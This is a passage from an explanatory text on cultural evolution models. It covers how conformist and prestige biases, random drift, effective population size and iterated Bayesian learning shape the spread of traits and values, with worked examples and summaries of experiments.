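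Hostility can also discourage assimilation by reducing its benefits. In the model by Giavazzi and colleagues, children weigh the gains from switching to the majority's identity against the losses. Suppose the minority is 10 percent of the population, and people lose 0.4 whenever they meet someone with a different identity. A child who switches gains 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 from easier dealings with the majority and loses 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 in dealings with the minority, a net gain of 0.32. If the parents' teaching imposes a loss of 0.2 on children who switch, and each child would also bear a personal loss, spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, then 24 percent switch. If half of the majority still treats those who switch as outsiders, the net gain falls to 0.14, and nobody switches.

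Bisin and Verdier extend a model by Darity and colleagues in which members of two racial groups either ignore race or identify strongly with their own group. Strong identification offers some protection against hostile members of the other group, so hostility in one group encourages hostility in the other. More contact between the groups makes strong identification less common where few people have it and more common where many do. A school that mixes children from the two groups could therefore weaken racial identification in some places and strengthen it in others.

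A state can instead offer a broad identity that includes the minority's, as when a country encourages people to see themselves as citizens first. In the 2026 survey's model, people are more likely to adopt the broad identity when they care more about social esteem and less about cultural distance. Parents who adopt it have less reason to pass on their particular trait. The majority adopts it first, so the minority's share of the population grows when concern for esteem is moderate. That share shrinks again once the minority adopts the broad identity too.

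Itoh and colleagues, whose model the survey also describes, compare direct pressure on a minority to assimilate with policies that make the majority more tolerant. Tolerance makes it easier for the minority to assimilate, and one generation's assimilation makes it easier for the next. They favor promoting tolerance to reach any given level of assimilation, partly because direct pressure often worsens friction over identity. In their model, the majority's tolerance grows at first as the minority assimilates, but it can fall later if the majority comes to see the minority as competitors.

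## Copying the majority

In the basic model a child copies one adult, but real children see many adults and may lean toward what most of them do. If 70 percent of adults hold a trait, a child who copies a random adult has a 70 percent chance of adopting it. Most children then adopt the majority's trait even though none of them favors the majority. A child with a conformist bias adopts the majority's trait with a probability greater than the trait's share among the people observed, here more than 70 percent.

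Social psychologists use the word "conformity" more broadly. In Solomon Asch's classic experiments, people had to say which of three lines was as long as a reference line. *The illusion of conformity* (Dubois, 2026) recounts that they were wrong less than 1 percent of the time when alone, but that over a third chose the wrong line when a group of actors all gave the same wrong answer. The actors clearly influenced them, but this is not evidence of a conformist bias. That would require people to adopt the majority's answer with a probability higher than the majority's share of the group, which is impossible when the group is unanimous.

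### The equation for three role models

In the simplest version of a model that Boyd and Richerson introduced in 1985, each learner observes three random adults. If all three hold the same trait, the learner adopts it. If two of them hold trait a, the learner adopts a with probability 2/3 + D/3, and if only one does, with probability 1/3 − D/3. D measures the bias toward the majority. At D = 0 learners copy in proportion to what they see, and at D = 1 they always adopt the majority's trait.

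Let p be the share of adults who hold a. A learner sees three holders of a with probability p³, two with probability 3p²(1 − p) and one with probability 3p(1 − p)². The share in the next generation is therefore

p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)(2/3 + D/3) + 3p(1 − p)²(1/3 − D/3)

The terms without D add up to p, which leaves

**p′ = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)**

Suppose 60 percent of adults hold *a* and *D* is 0.5. Of 1,000 learners, 216 see three holders of *a* and all adopt it. Another 432 see two, and five-sixths of these learners (360) adopt it. Of the 288 who see one, a sixth (48) adopt it. In total, 624 learners adopt *a*, so its share rises from 60 to 62.4 percent.

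| Generation | D = 0.5, starting at 60% | D = 0.5, starting at 40% | D = 0, starting at 60% | D = −0.5, starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 37.6% | 60.0% | 57.6% |
| 5 | 77.3% | 22.7% | 60.0% | 52.4% |
| 10 | 96.7% | 3.3% | 60.0% | 50.6% |

When D is positive, a trait that starts with more than half the population spreads to everyone, and one that starts with less than half disappears, whatever its merits. When D is negative, learners have an anticonformist bias. They adopt the more common trait less often than its share of the population would suggest, so the population moves toward an even split.

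Conformist bias also makes it harder for minority parents to keep their trait alive. Suppose parents choose their effort as in Bisin and Verdier's model, but children whose parents fail to pass on their trait observe three adults instead of copying one. A rare trait then survives only if its parents' intolerance exceeds D. With the earlier intolerances of 0.6 for a and 0.3 for b, both traits survive at D = 0.2, but b disappears at D = 0.5. At D = 0.7, neither trait could recover once it became rare.

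### More traits and more role models

Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, extended the model to any number of traits. With three role models, each trait's share changes according to

pᵢ′ = pᵢ + Dpᵢ(pᵢ − S)

where S is the sum of all the squared shares, or the probability that two random adults hold the same trait. A trait no longer needs a majority to win. If three traits start at 40, 35 and 25 percent and D is positive, the one at 40 percent eventually takes over. Only traits that tie exactly for first place can coexist.

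Lumping the alternatives together can therefore mislead. If learners have a weak anticonformist bias, a model with only "A" and "not A" predicts that half the population will end up with trait A. But if there are 1,000 traits, they all end up equally common, so A's share is 0.1 percent.

With more than three role models, learners may treat a narrow majority differently from a wide one. Denton and colleagues cite an experiment in which female fruit flies watched other females mate with males painted pink or green. When 60 percent of the others chose one color, more than 60 percent of the observers did too, but when 83 percent chose it, fewer than 83 percent followed. Human fashions might work the same way. Suppose people have an 80 percent chance of adopting a style when three of their five role models have it, but only a 72 percent chance when four do. A style that starts with more than half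 of the population, but not all of it, then settles at 79 percent, so two styles coexist indefinitely even though nobody prefers either.

The number of role models doesn't affect the final outcome if learners always favor the more common traits. But it can make a large difference if they strongly favor rare ones, because a rare trait may become so popular in one generation that the next avoids it. In one example with three traits and 15 role models, the shares of two traits alternate between 26 and 41 percent while the third stays at 33. An even stronger bias toward rare traits produces chaos, in which the shares fluctuate without settling into a pattern.

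### When a conformist bias should evolve

A majority can be right more often than any one of its members. Suppose 60 percent of a region's residents do what suits local conditions. A newcomer who copies one resident gets it right 60 percent of the time. Following the majority of three residents raises this to 65 percent, and following the majority of eleven raises it to 75 percent. But if conditions have just changed and only 40 percent of residents have adjusted, the same three methods succeed 40, 35 and 25 percent of the time.

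A conformist bias should help people who move between places with different conditions and harm people whose own conditions keep changing. In 1998 Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd concluded from their model that natural selection would favor the bias under a wide range of conditions. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* (Manning, Thompson and Morgan, 2024) reviews later models, which gave less support to that conclusion. In one by Whitehead and Richerson, the bias strengthens during stable periods until a population can no longer adopt a better behavior after the environment changes, and the population tends toward extinction. These models suggest that selection favors a moderate bias that personal experience can often override.

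People seem to distinguish between changes of place and changes over time. In *Dynamic social learning in temporally and spatially variable environments*, Deffner, Kleinow and McElreath (2020) had 237 participants learn a task in groups, with some people moving between groups. Participants relied more on social learning, including conformist learning, after a change of place than after a change over time.

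The evolutionary argument depends on people judging independently and being right more often than not. If most residents copied one another, a majority of eleven might reflect the judgment of one or two people. The argument also applies more easily to farming methods than to values, where it is often unclear what it would mean for the majority to be right.

### How groups stay different

When 5 percent of the people whom children copied in each region came from the other, random copying could not preserve the difference between the two regions. Suppose the mixing stays the same but children now observe three adults with D = 0.5, and trait a starts at 60 percent in one region and 40 percent in the other. Each region becomes more uniform, and the gap between them widens until the shares reach 91 and 9 percent, where they stay. If D is below about 0.22, the bias toward the majority is too weak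 to offset the mixing and the gap closes.

A shared preference for a can also erase the difference between the regions. Suppose this preference is slight and adds sp(1 − p) to a's share each generation. In a region without outside contact, it moves the tipping point from one-half to ½ − s/(2D). With D = 0.5 and s = 0.1, a takes over from any share above 40 percent. If s is greater than D, a takes over in every region from any starting share.

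The problem is worse for values that come in degrees. A conformist moves toward the group's average, but even a slight shared leaning shifts that average a little each time people copy, and nothing moves it back. Morgan and Thompson, whose model Manning and colleagues build on, found that such leanings tend to outweigh conformist bias. Manning and colleagues add that researchers have reported conformist bias in several other species, few of which have traditions as stable as human ones.

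They propose that people preserve group differences by rewarding those who follow local norms and penalizing those who don't. Among the Turkana, herders in East Africa, men who fail to join dangerous cattle raids are beaten by others of their age. In Manning and colleagues' simulations, people do better when their behavior is typical of their own group and distinguishes it from others. Groups then stay different unless they all lean very strongly toward the same behavior. This applies to behavior that marks group membership, such as dress or accent. They expect all groups to converge on behavior that neither marks a group nor has practical use.

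### Why conformity can hinder cooperation

Some theorists argue that conformist bias helps cooperation evolve. Within a group, people who cheat usually do better than people who cooperate, so anyone who copies successful people will learn to cheat. But groups of cooperators do better than groups of cheaters. If conformity keeps groups uniform, competition between groups might outweigh the advantage of cheating within them.

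*Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour* (Molleman, Pen and Weissing, 2013) tested this with a model of 1,000 people in 10 to 200 groups, starting with a single cooperator. People mostly copied either the majority or those with higher payoffs in their own group, and occasionally copied someone from a more successful group. Cooperation became more likely to take over as people relied more on the majority, but only because they relied less on payoffs, which favor cheating. Cooperation did even better when random copying replaced conformist learning.

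The reason is that cooperation has to enter each new group through one person. In a group of cheats, a lone cooperator earns less than everyone else and is in the minority, so copying the successful and copying the majority both favor switching back to cheating. In the three-role-model equation, a very rare trait keeps only 1 − D of its share each generation, or half when D is 0.5. Any new value, good or bad, faces this obstacle.

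Conformist bias can protect cooperation once most of a group cooperates. Its effect on cooperation also depends on how groups compete. If successful groups replace others entirely, the bias may help cooperation spread, since cooperators then don't have to win over an uncooperative majority one person at a time. Molleman and colleagues cite a simulation study that found this effect.

### What people do in experiments

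The clearest evidence for conformist bias comes from laboratory experiments. *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals* (Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen, 2019) describes one in which adults judged whether two rotated shapes were the same, saw their group's answers and could then revise their own. Their revisions fitted a conformist bias, particularly when they saw more than ten other people's answers. In another experiment, by Muthukrishna and colleagues, people picked the longest of two to six lines, and the bias was stronger when there were more lines. This makes sense if people compare an answer's popularity with chance, because an answer chosen by 40 percent of a group is less popular than chance would predict when there are two options, but more popular when there are six.

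Results for children vary. In one study, children aged 3 and 4 went against the majority unless it was unanimous, while 7-year-olds were strongly conformist. In another, conformist bias grew during childhood but was not statistically significant until the early teens.

Evidence from everyday settings is weaker. In *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012) invited visitors at Edinburgh Zoo to write or draw answers on cards to questions such as "What do scientists do?", and offered a small prize for the best. Sixteen sample answers hung above the desk, and the researchers varied how many were written rather than drawn over 35 sessions. They analyzed 738 cards after discarding a third for poor quality.

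| Written answers on display | Written answers from visitors |
|---|---|
| 0% | 35% |
| 25% | 61% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 75% | 78% |
| 100% | 93% |

The display clearly influenced whether visitors wrote or drew their answers. If visitors had a conformist bias, their choices would have responded most to changes in the display when it was split about evenly between the two formats. Instead, they responded most when nearly all the displayed answers were in one format. Claidière and colleagues conclude that visitors copied roughly in proportion to what they saw. Visitors did not know how the judges would choose the best answers, and theory predicts a conformist bias under this kind of uncertainty. However, many participants seem to have been children, and choosing between writing and drawing carries none of the social pressure that surrounds religion or politics.

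Other studies that Claidière and colleagues review also found little conformist bias. In a computer game designed by McElreath and colleagues, most players ignored what others did, and the rest copied choices either in proportion to how common they were or with a small conformist bias. When Coultas varied how many people in a computer room balanced their keyboard covers on top of the computer, others copied them disproportionately only when the majority was very large.

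The zoo experiment also shows how a large majority can form without conformist bias. Visitors had a slight content bias, meaning that they preferred one option, writing, for its own qualities. Even when every sample on display was a drawing, over a third of them wrote. If each session's answers became the next session's display, the share of written answers would rise from 0 to 41 percent, then to 62 and 73 percent, and level off at 85 percent, based on a straight line fitted to the data. Claidière and colleagues predict roughly 80 percent, which matches a slightly curved fit.

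With a conformist bias, the final majority depends on which option was ahead at the start, whereas in the zoo's case, writing would become the majority from any starting point, even a display of only drawings. So a large majority in one group is weak evidence of how its members learn. Similar groups that started differently and stay different despite contact are better evidence of conformity, though enforced norms could have the same effect.

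### The dispute over S-shaped curves

Outside the laboratory, researchers often look for conformist bias by plotting the probability that an individual adopts a trait against the share of the population that has it. Random copying gives a straight diagonal line, and conformist bias gives an S-shaped curve. With D = 0.5, for example, a learner has a 15 percent chance of adopting a trait that 20 percent of the population holds and an 85 percent chance of adopting one that 80 percent holds. In the best-known case, Lucy Aplin and colleagues trained a few wild great tits to open a puzzle box by sliding its door left or right, and other birds copied the more common local method disproportionately often.

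Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, questioned this kind of evidence. They simulated ten learning rules in populations of 100, and two rules without a conformist bias also produced results that fitted an S-curve better than a line. Under one rule, everyone preferred the same trait, and under the other, everyone copied a random member of the same set of five, as might happen if people learn only from a few prestigious individuals. Five people are more likely than a hundred to agree by chance, so a trait that is common in the population is often even more common among the five.

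Smaldino, Aplin and Farine reran the simulations in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission* (2018) and found that the first result came from how Acerbi and colleagues had combined their data. Every run started with an even split, so shares above one-half came almost entirely from runs in which everyone preferred trait A, and shares below one-half from runs in which everyone preferred B. Each set of runs gave a straight line, and joining the two lines produced something like an S. When the starting shares varied, the S disappeared. The result for small sets of role models held up only with five or fewer role models in a population of 100 or fewer. Smaldino and colleagues argue that field researchers would easily notice such leaders.

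In their *Reply to ‘Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission’* (2018), Acerbi and colleagues accepted the explanation for the first result but pointed out that real studies also pool data from separate groups. They added that small animal groups with a few leaders are not unusual, and that most studies of conformity had not ruled them out. They also argued that the great tits' curve could have arisen without conformity. Random copying can produce an S-curve if researchers compare each choice with more than about 2,000 earlier actions, and Acerbi and colleagues arrived at 2,202 by multiplying the 367 birds by the roughly six actions each had seen. They withdrew this argument in an *Author Correction* (2019) because the threshold applied to the number of actions each bird had seen, not to the total.

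The great tit result therefore holds despite this objection. An S-curve is still reasonable evidence of conformist bias when researchers have ruled out shared preferences and the influence of a few dominant role models. Experiments that control what each learner sees are more convincing, because researchers don't have to infer individual behavior from a pattern in the whole population.

Even a genuine trend toward the majority can arise without anyone comparing numbers. Eriksson, Cownden and Strimling (2017), in *Social learning may lead to population level conformity*, modeled people who observe one person at a time and become somewhat more likely to do what they just saw. Suppose someone does B with probability x, and seeing B raises x by γx(1 − x), so that undecided people change most and committed people hardly at all. If everyone starts with the same x, equal to B's share p, the expected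 change is γp(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is the conformist equation with γ in place of D. If seeing B instead raises x by γ(1 − x), the trend disappears, and if it raises x by γ(1 − x)², the trend becomes anticonformist.

If people do respond to majorities, the outcome depends on whether they count people or actions. Morgan and colleagues give the example of a behavior that 26 percent of people perform, but three times as often as the others perform the alternative, so that it makes up 51 percent of the actions people see. Conformist learners who count people would abandon the behavior, while those who count actions would make it universal. A minority that talks about its values constantly could therefore win over learners who count actions.

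## Copying the prestigious and the successful

Conformist learners give equal weight to everyone they observe, but many learners pay more attention to some people than others. A young hunter with a success bias imitates whoever brings home the most meat. With a prestige bias, he imitates whoever other people respect, attend to or copy. Both biases often lead him to imitate the same person, but with a prestige bias he doesn't need to see how much meat each hunter brings home.

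### Why deference is informative

Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, explain prestige as a consequence of social learning. Learners benefit from copying the most skilled people, but learning a difficult skill requires spending time near an expert, so they offer experts praise, help and favors in exchange for access. Once many people do this, newcomers can tell who the experts are from how others treat them, and natural selection favors newcomers who use this cue. Henrich and Gil-White distinguish prestige, which people confer freely, from dominance, which rests on force or threats.

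Suppose a good hunter brings home meat on 40 percent of days and a poor one on 30 percent. A learner who watches both for one day, and guesses when they do equally well, identifies the better hunter only 55 percent of the time. But if 101 other people have each watched on a different day and chosen whom to follow in the same way, a learner who picks the hunter with more followers will be right about 84 percent of the time.

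Copying prestigious people, like following a majority, works only if most people judged for themselves. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* (Egozi and Ram, 2023) models the effects of success and popularity separately. Better traits spread when learners respond to signs of success, much as they do under natural selection, but favoring people whom many others have already chosen mostly amplifies the effects of luck.

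Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) point out in *Prestige-biased social learning* that if many people defer to the same expert, each has little chance of learning from that expert, so deferring may not be worthwhile.

### Fixed prestige and prestige that grows

Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024), in *Formalising prestige bias*, compared two ways of modeling prestige. In their simulations, 100 people each hold one of two traits, neither better than the other. In every round, each person chooses someone, copies that person's trait, and then has a small chance of switching to the other trait. *Formalising prestige bias* gives the probability of choosing person k as

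**qₖ = vₖ^ξ / Σvⱼ^ξ**

Here v is a person's prestige, the sum runs over everyone, and ξ is the strength of the bias. At ξ = 0, people choose at random.

In the first version, prestige is a fixed feature of the person, such as a job title. Ten people have a prestige of 10 and the other 90 have a prestige of 1. At ξ = 1, the top ten hold 100 of the 190 units of prestige, so they receive 52.6 percent of all copying.

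| Strength of the bias (ξ) | Share of copying that goes to the top 10% | Share for each of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.4 | 21.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 52.6% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 9.2% |

In the second version, prestige is the number of times others have chosen a person. Everyone starts equal, but whoever gains an early lead attracts more copying. At ξ = 1, someone who has been chosen 14 times is 3.5 times as likely to be chosen next as someone who has been chosen 4 times.

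When people rarely switched traits spontaneously (about one switch in the whole population every 20 rounds), one trait soon spread to nearly everyone in both versions, and the other occasionally replaced it. When there was about one switch per round, the shares fluctuated under fixed prestige and neither trait became established, but under growing prestige one trait would take over for a while and then give way to the other, often abruptly. At ξ = 1, a trait's share sometimes changed by more than 80 percentage points in a single round.

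The table helps explain the difference. With fixed prestige and ξ = 1, each of the top ten has only about five followers, so one leader's change of mind has a limited effect. If nearly everyone copies the same person, that person's change of mind converts nearly everyone. Nakata and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to how unequal prestige becomes, and think a fixed but very unequal distribution could have a similar effect. They compare the sudden reversals to trends on social media. They also acknowledge that their second version is unrealistic in one respect, because almost everyone ends up copying one person who never loses that position.

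### Whom people copy in experiments

Even small children use other people's attention to decide whom to copy. Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012), in *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, showed 23 children aged 3 and 4 a video of two adults playing with a toy in different ways while two bystanders watched only one of them for ten seconds. In other clips, each adult chose a snack or a drink, used a new toy or named an object, and the children then faced the same choices. The odds that children would copy a given adult were 2.37 times as high if the bystanders had watched that adult, which means that children copied the watched adult about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The bystanders' attention had no clear effect on what children called the object.

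In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) let prestige develop among the participants. They recruited 269 people to play a 100-question online quiz in groups of up to ten. Players could answer for themselves or copy someone in their group. For the first 40 questions, those who wanted to copy saw either the other players' scores or only random ID numbers. For the last 60, they could choose between two kinds of information.

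| Information in the first round | Choice in the second round | What players preferred |
|---|---|---|
| ID numbers | ID numbers or times copied | no clear preference |
| Scores | ID numbers or times copied | times copied |
| Scores | scores or times copied | scores |

Players relied on prestige when it reflected success and they could not see success directly, as Henrich and Gil-White's theory predicts. Players in the first row also leaned toward the number of times copied, which was meaningless in their case, but the estimate was too uncertain to show a real preference. Average scores were 67 percent in the first condition and about 70 percent in the other two, a difference that could be due to chance. The three best players were all in the first condition, where nobody could see scores, and others copied them only two, three and five times.

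An earlier experiment by Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi fits the theory less well. As Jiménez and Mesoudi describe it, participants designed virtual arrowheads and could see how long others had supposedly looked at each design. When they could also see the other players' scores, they relied on the viewing times just as much, although these had nothing to do with success. This may have been habit, since they had seen only viewing times in the earlier rounds.

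Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, measured how strongly people respond to prestige. Their 800 participants, in groups of ten, judged whether a screen showed more blue or more yellow dots and then chose a group member to copy. They could see how often others had copied each member and how accurate that member had been on the last one, three, five or ten trials. Morgan and colleagues estimated sensitivity to prestige, which plays the same role as ξ, at 2.76. In the fixed-prestige version of Nakata and colleagues' model, a ξ of 2.76 would direct 98.5 percent of copying to the top ten people. Influence in the experimental groups was less concentrated, partly because participants also considered accuracy.

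Participants gave prestige 3.35 times as much weight as accuracy when they could see each member's accuracy on only one trial, and 0.4 times as much when they could see ten. Relying on prestige seems sensible when better information is scarce, but prestige was also a poorer guide to who was accurate in the one-trial condition, because the people whose choices created it had little information either.

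### Admiration outside the expert's field

Henrich and Gil-White wrote that prestige can be specific to one field, but also that prestigious people are influential beyond their expertise. Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, tested this by repeating the quiz with 397 people and counting separately how often players copied each person on geography, art, languages and weights. Players preferred counts from the current topic, then counts from all topics combined, then counts from one different topic, and lastly random ID numbers. When they could choose only between the last two, they copied on 7 percent of questions, compared with 14 to 20 percent in the other conditions.

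Players were sometimes wrong to prefer specialists. For geography and languages, a person's total first-round score predicted later performance better than their score on that topic alone.

In a second study by Chudek and colleagues, 48 children were even more selective. When bystanders had watched a woman use objects, children copied how she used other objects but not her taste in food, and the reverse was true when bystanders had watched her eat or drink. Children copied the watched woman 69 percent of the time within the same area and 52 percent outside it. Most could not say whom the bystanders had watched.

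Adults in real groups also seem to distinguish between kinds of prestige. In *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, Brand and Mesoudi (2019) studied chess, rowing and other clubs in Cornwall and found that members' prestige was unrelated to their quiz scores. When groups nominated someone to play a bonus round for them, they favored the highest scorers over the most respected members.

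The quiz players knew all four topics and could see who did well in each. People who know little about a subject may not be able to tell which kind of expert is relevant, or may have no access to one. This could explain the influence of celebrities on politics or medicine, which otherwise seems inconsistent with these results.

### How useless and harmful habits spread

Learners often cannot tell why a successful person succeeds. A hunter may owe his success to his bow, his tracking, his diet or his sleep, so Henrich and Gil-White expect learners to copy many of his habits at once. They may copy useless habits too.

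In a hypothetical village of 100 hunters, 20 use a better bow, and each of them is three times as likely as any other hunter to attract a learner. Fifteen of the 20 also wear a charm that does nothing, as do 20 of the other 80, so 35 percent of all hunters wear it. If learners copy bow and charm together, 46 percent of the next generation will wear the charm, and 75 percent will once everyone has the better bow.

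Even a harmful charm can spread for a while. If the charm frightens game and makes its wearers 10 percent less likely to attract learners, it still reaches 64 percent of hunters after four generations. It takes 17 generations to fall below its original share.

The harmful charm eventually declines because learners respond to success. If prestige depends on something other than success, nothing may correct the error. Nakata and colleagues describe a model by Ihara in which people who seek prestige have fewer children as a result. The behavior spreads anyway, because others copy those who have prestige. A model by Mesoudi suggests that prestige bias, together with other kinds of social learning, could cause copycat suicides. Boyd and Richerson argued that a harmful trait can also escalate. If people admire those who take a practice furthest, imitators become more extreme, and anyone who wants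 to stand out must then go further still.

There is less direct evidence that people copy useless or harmful behavior because of prestige. In one experiment that Jiménez and Mesoudi review, five-year-olds watched an adult get a sticker out of a box, and they copied more of the pointless steps when the adult was their head teacher than when it was a stranger. But the head teacher was also familiar and had authority. In a later experiment with unfamiliar adults, children copied pointless steps equally often whether or not bystanders had watched the adult.

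Another study that Jiménez and Mesoudi describe found that anti-vaccination messages from doctors had a particularly strong influence on people's vaccination decisions. The analysis was exploratory, but the danger is plausible because people usually have good reason to trust doctors about vaccines. Lenfesty and Morgan (2019) note in *By Reverence, Not Fear* that prestigious people can also use their status to exploit and manipulate followers.

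### Whether people evolved to copy the prestigious

Henrich and Gil-White think natural selection produced prestige bias. Many theorists believe that people inherit mental mechanisms specialized for learning social norms, and some include prestige bias among them. Heyes (2023) questions this kind of explanation in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, arguing that the inherited mechanisms are general and serve many purposes in many species, and that children build the specialized ones through interaction with other people. On this view, children might learn to copy admired people because doing so tends to work out well, or because adults tell them whom to admire.

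Some evidence favors a more specialized mechanism. Chudek and colleagues found that children copied the woman whom the bystanders watched in some areas but not others. If the children had simply looked at her longer and remembered her better, they should have copied her in every area. The bias was also no stronger in older children than in younger ones. However, a child of three has already had plenty of chances to learn that people watch those worth watching. Chudek and colleagues accept that children may learn the bias with help from other inborn mechanisms, which may have evolved for different purposes.

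To address the question, Morgan and colleagues simulated the evolution of 2,000 individuals who inherited a sensitivity to prestige. Those who copied more skilled individuals had more offspring. After 5,000 generations, the population's sensitivity closely matched the value measured in the dots experiment, and Morgan and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prestige is probably an evolved adaptation. The match suggests that people respond to prestige about as strongly as they should in tasks like the dots experiment. But people could also have learned a useful level of sensitivity from experience, so the simulation doesn't rule out Heyes's explanation.

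If Heyes is right, parents and teachers have more influence over whom the next generation copies, because they help form the habit of copying as well as supply the examples.

### From skills to values

Most of these experiments involve a correct answer or a reward, and moral values usually have neither. A man's skill at hunting is little evidence that he is right about marriage or religion. Whom people admire also depends on what they already value. Jiménez and Mesoudi note that a suit may signal prestige in much of society but not among punks, who may be more impressed by a multicolored Mohawk. Prestige bias could therefore help spread a value among people who admire the same things, but it doesn't explain how they came to admire them.

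The closest evidence on norms comes from Fiji, where women avoid certain foods during pregnancy and breastfeeding. They learn these taboos mainly from older female relatives. But in a study that Jiménez and Mesoudi cite, almost a quarter of the women said they had learned them from respected "wise women", and almost a third from elders. These taboos may protect mothers and babies, so they are more like practical knowledge than beliefs about justice are.

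People who are respected for a skill do not always have influence over their community's decisions. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, good hunters receive more respect, but schooling and fluency in Spanish, not hunting ability, predicted who had influence when a village meeting settled a dispute.

Prestige has mixed effects on taste, which also has no correct answers. In one experiment, people liked quotations no better when researchers attributed them to famous people such as Van Gogh. In another, art experts rated portraits more highly when told the portraits belonged to a prestigious New York museum, but the museum's name had little effect on laypeople's ratings.

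Prestige could have more effect on values such as generosity, which benefit a group only if enough members share them. Nakata and colleagues cite a model by Henrich and others of how prestige might promote cooperation. Suppose each contribution to a common project costs 1 and produces 3, which a group of five shares equally. A lone contributor gets back 0.6 and so loses 0.4. But if the contributor is a respected leader and two others contribute as well, the leader gets back 1.8 and gains 0.8. The two followers would each do better by keeping their contribution, so the group's generosity depends on them continuing to copy the leader.

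## How values change by chance and by learners' own leanings

Even if every child copies a random adult and neither trait has an advantage, the shares of the two traits change a little each generation, which is called random drift. In an evenly split population of 1,000, for example, 512 children might happen to copy holders of a and 488 holders of b. Random drift is only one cause of value drift, which covers every unintended change of values. The economist Robin Hanson also means something much broader than random drift when he warns that modern culture is drifting in a harmful direction.

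If p is a trait's share and N children copy adults independently, the typical change in one generation (its standard deviation) is

**√[p(1 − p)/N]**

For an even split and N = 1,000, the typical change is 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. If all 1,000 children copy the same ten randomly chosen adults, the typical change is 16 points, because the shares then depend almost entirely on which ten adults were chosen.

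Drift favors no trait, but its effects accumulate because each generation starts where the last one ended. Without new ideas or outside contact, one trait eventually replaces the others, and each trait's chance of doing so equals its current share. Starting from an even split, this takes about 1,400 generations on average in a population of 1,000, but fewer than 20 if everyone copies the same ten people each generation.

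In a small village, drift can eliminate a trait even when parents transmit it at a higher rate than the alternative. If 5 of 50 villagers hold a trait with a transmission rate of 0.3, and the other trait's rate is 0.2, the rarer trait dies out in about a third of such villages. It would almost never die out if 500 of 5,000 people held it.

### Effective population size

The strength of drift therefore depends on how evenly children spread their attention among adults as well as on the number of adults. Geneticists measure it by effective population size, the size of an idealized population in which random drift would be as strong as in the real one. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, adapted the measure to culture. For a population of constant size N, it is

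**Ne = (N − 1)/σ²**

where σ² is the variance in how many children copy each adult. If children choose at random among 1,000 adults, most adults have zero, one or two followers, σ² is about 1, and Ne is about 1,000. If only ten adults teach, each has about 100 followers and the other 990 have none. The variance is then 99.9, and Ne is 999/99.9 = 10.

Prestige also reduces the effective population size. In one simulation of fixed prestige, ten people out of 100 attracted 52.6 percent of all copying, and the effective size was about 33. Effective size can differ between traits in the same population. If children in one town learned manners from hundreds of adults and religious doctrine from three priests, doctrine would drift much faster.

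Teaching by a few people also reduces variety. Suppose one learner in 10,000 invents something new instead of copying. In the long run, two random members of a population of 1,000 hold different variants 17 percent of the time if everyone can be a role model, but 0.2 percent of the time if only ten people can. A past collapse in numbers also lowers the effective size. In an example from Deffner and colleagues, a population of 1,000 that shrank to ten people for one of the last ten generations has an effective size of about 92.

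Effective size can exceed the real number of people. In Deffner and colleagues' simulations, this happened when people learned mostly from near neighbors, because influence was spread more evenly than it would be by chance. Networks with a few very well-connected people reduced effective size.

However, a large effective size doesn't guarantee variety. Migration between two groups left effective size unchanged but made each group more varied. Under a strong conformist bias, variety stayed low but effective size fell only briefly, because it hardly matters whom a child copies once nearly everyone holds the same trait.

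Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, suggests random copying as a null hypothesis for markets in which people see one another's choices. It is enough to explain why a few pop albums sell far more than the rest, but it cannot plausibly explain the rise in American support for same-sex marriage from 27 to 60 percent in 19 years. Even if the whole country had adopted the views of the same ten random people, a rise that large would have had only about a 3 percent chance of happening. With a hundred role models, it would have been practically impossible.

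### Chains of learners who share a leaning

Values can also change in a consistent direction because learners find some of them easier to adopt. In iterated learning, each learner in a chain learns from the output of the one before, as in the game of telephone. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up if everyone learns by Bayes' rule:

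**P(h | d) = P(d | h)P(h) / P(d)**

Here h is a hypothesis about what the teacher holds, and d is what the learner observes. The prior, P(h), is the probability the learner gives the hypothesis before observing anything. P(d | h) is how likely the observation would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(d) is how likely the observation is overall. Griffiths and Kalish studied languages, but the mathematics also applies to values, and chains of language models have the same structure.

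Suppose all learners have a prior of 0.8 for value A and 0.2 for value B. Each sees the previous person act once, and the act fits that person's value 90 percent of the time. A learner who sees an act typical of B gives A a probability of

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.308

After an act typical of A, the probability of A is 0.973. The learner then adopts A with the probability the rule gives, which Griffiths and Kalish call sampling. If the first teacher holds B, the first learner adopts A with probability 0.9 × 0.308 + 0.1 × 0.973 = 0.37.

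| Learner | Chance of holding A if the first teacher holds B | Chance of holding A if the first teacher holds A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 91% |
| 2 | 57% | 86% |
| 3 | 68% | 83% |
| 5 | 77% | 81% |
| 10 | 80% | 80% |

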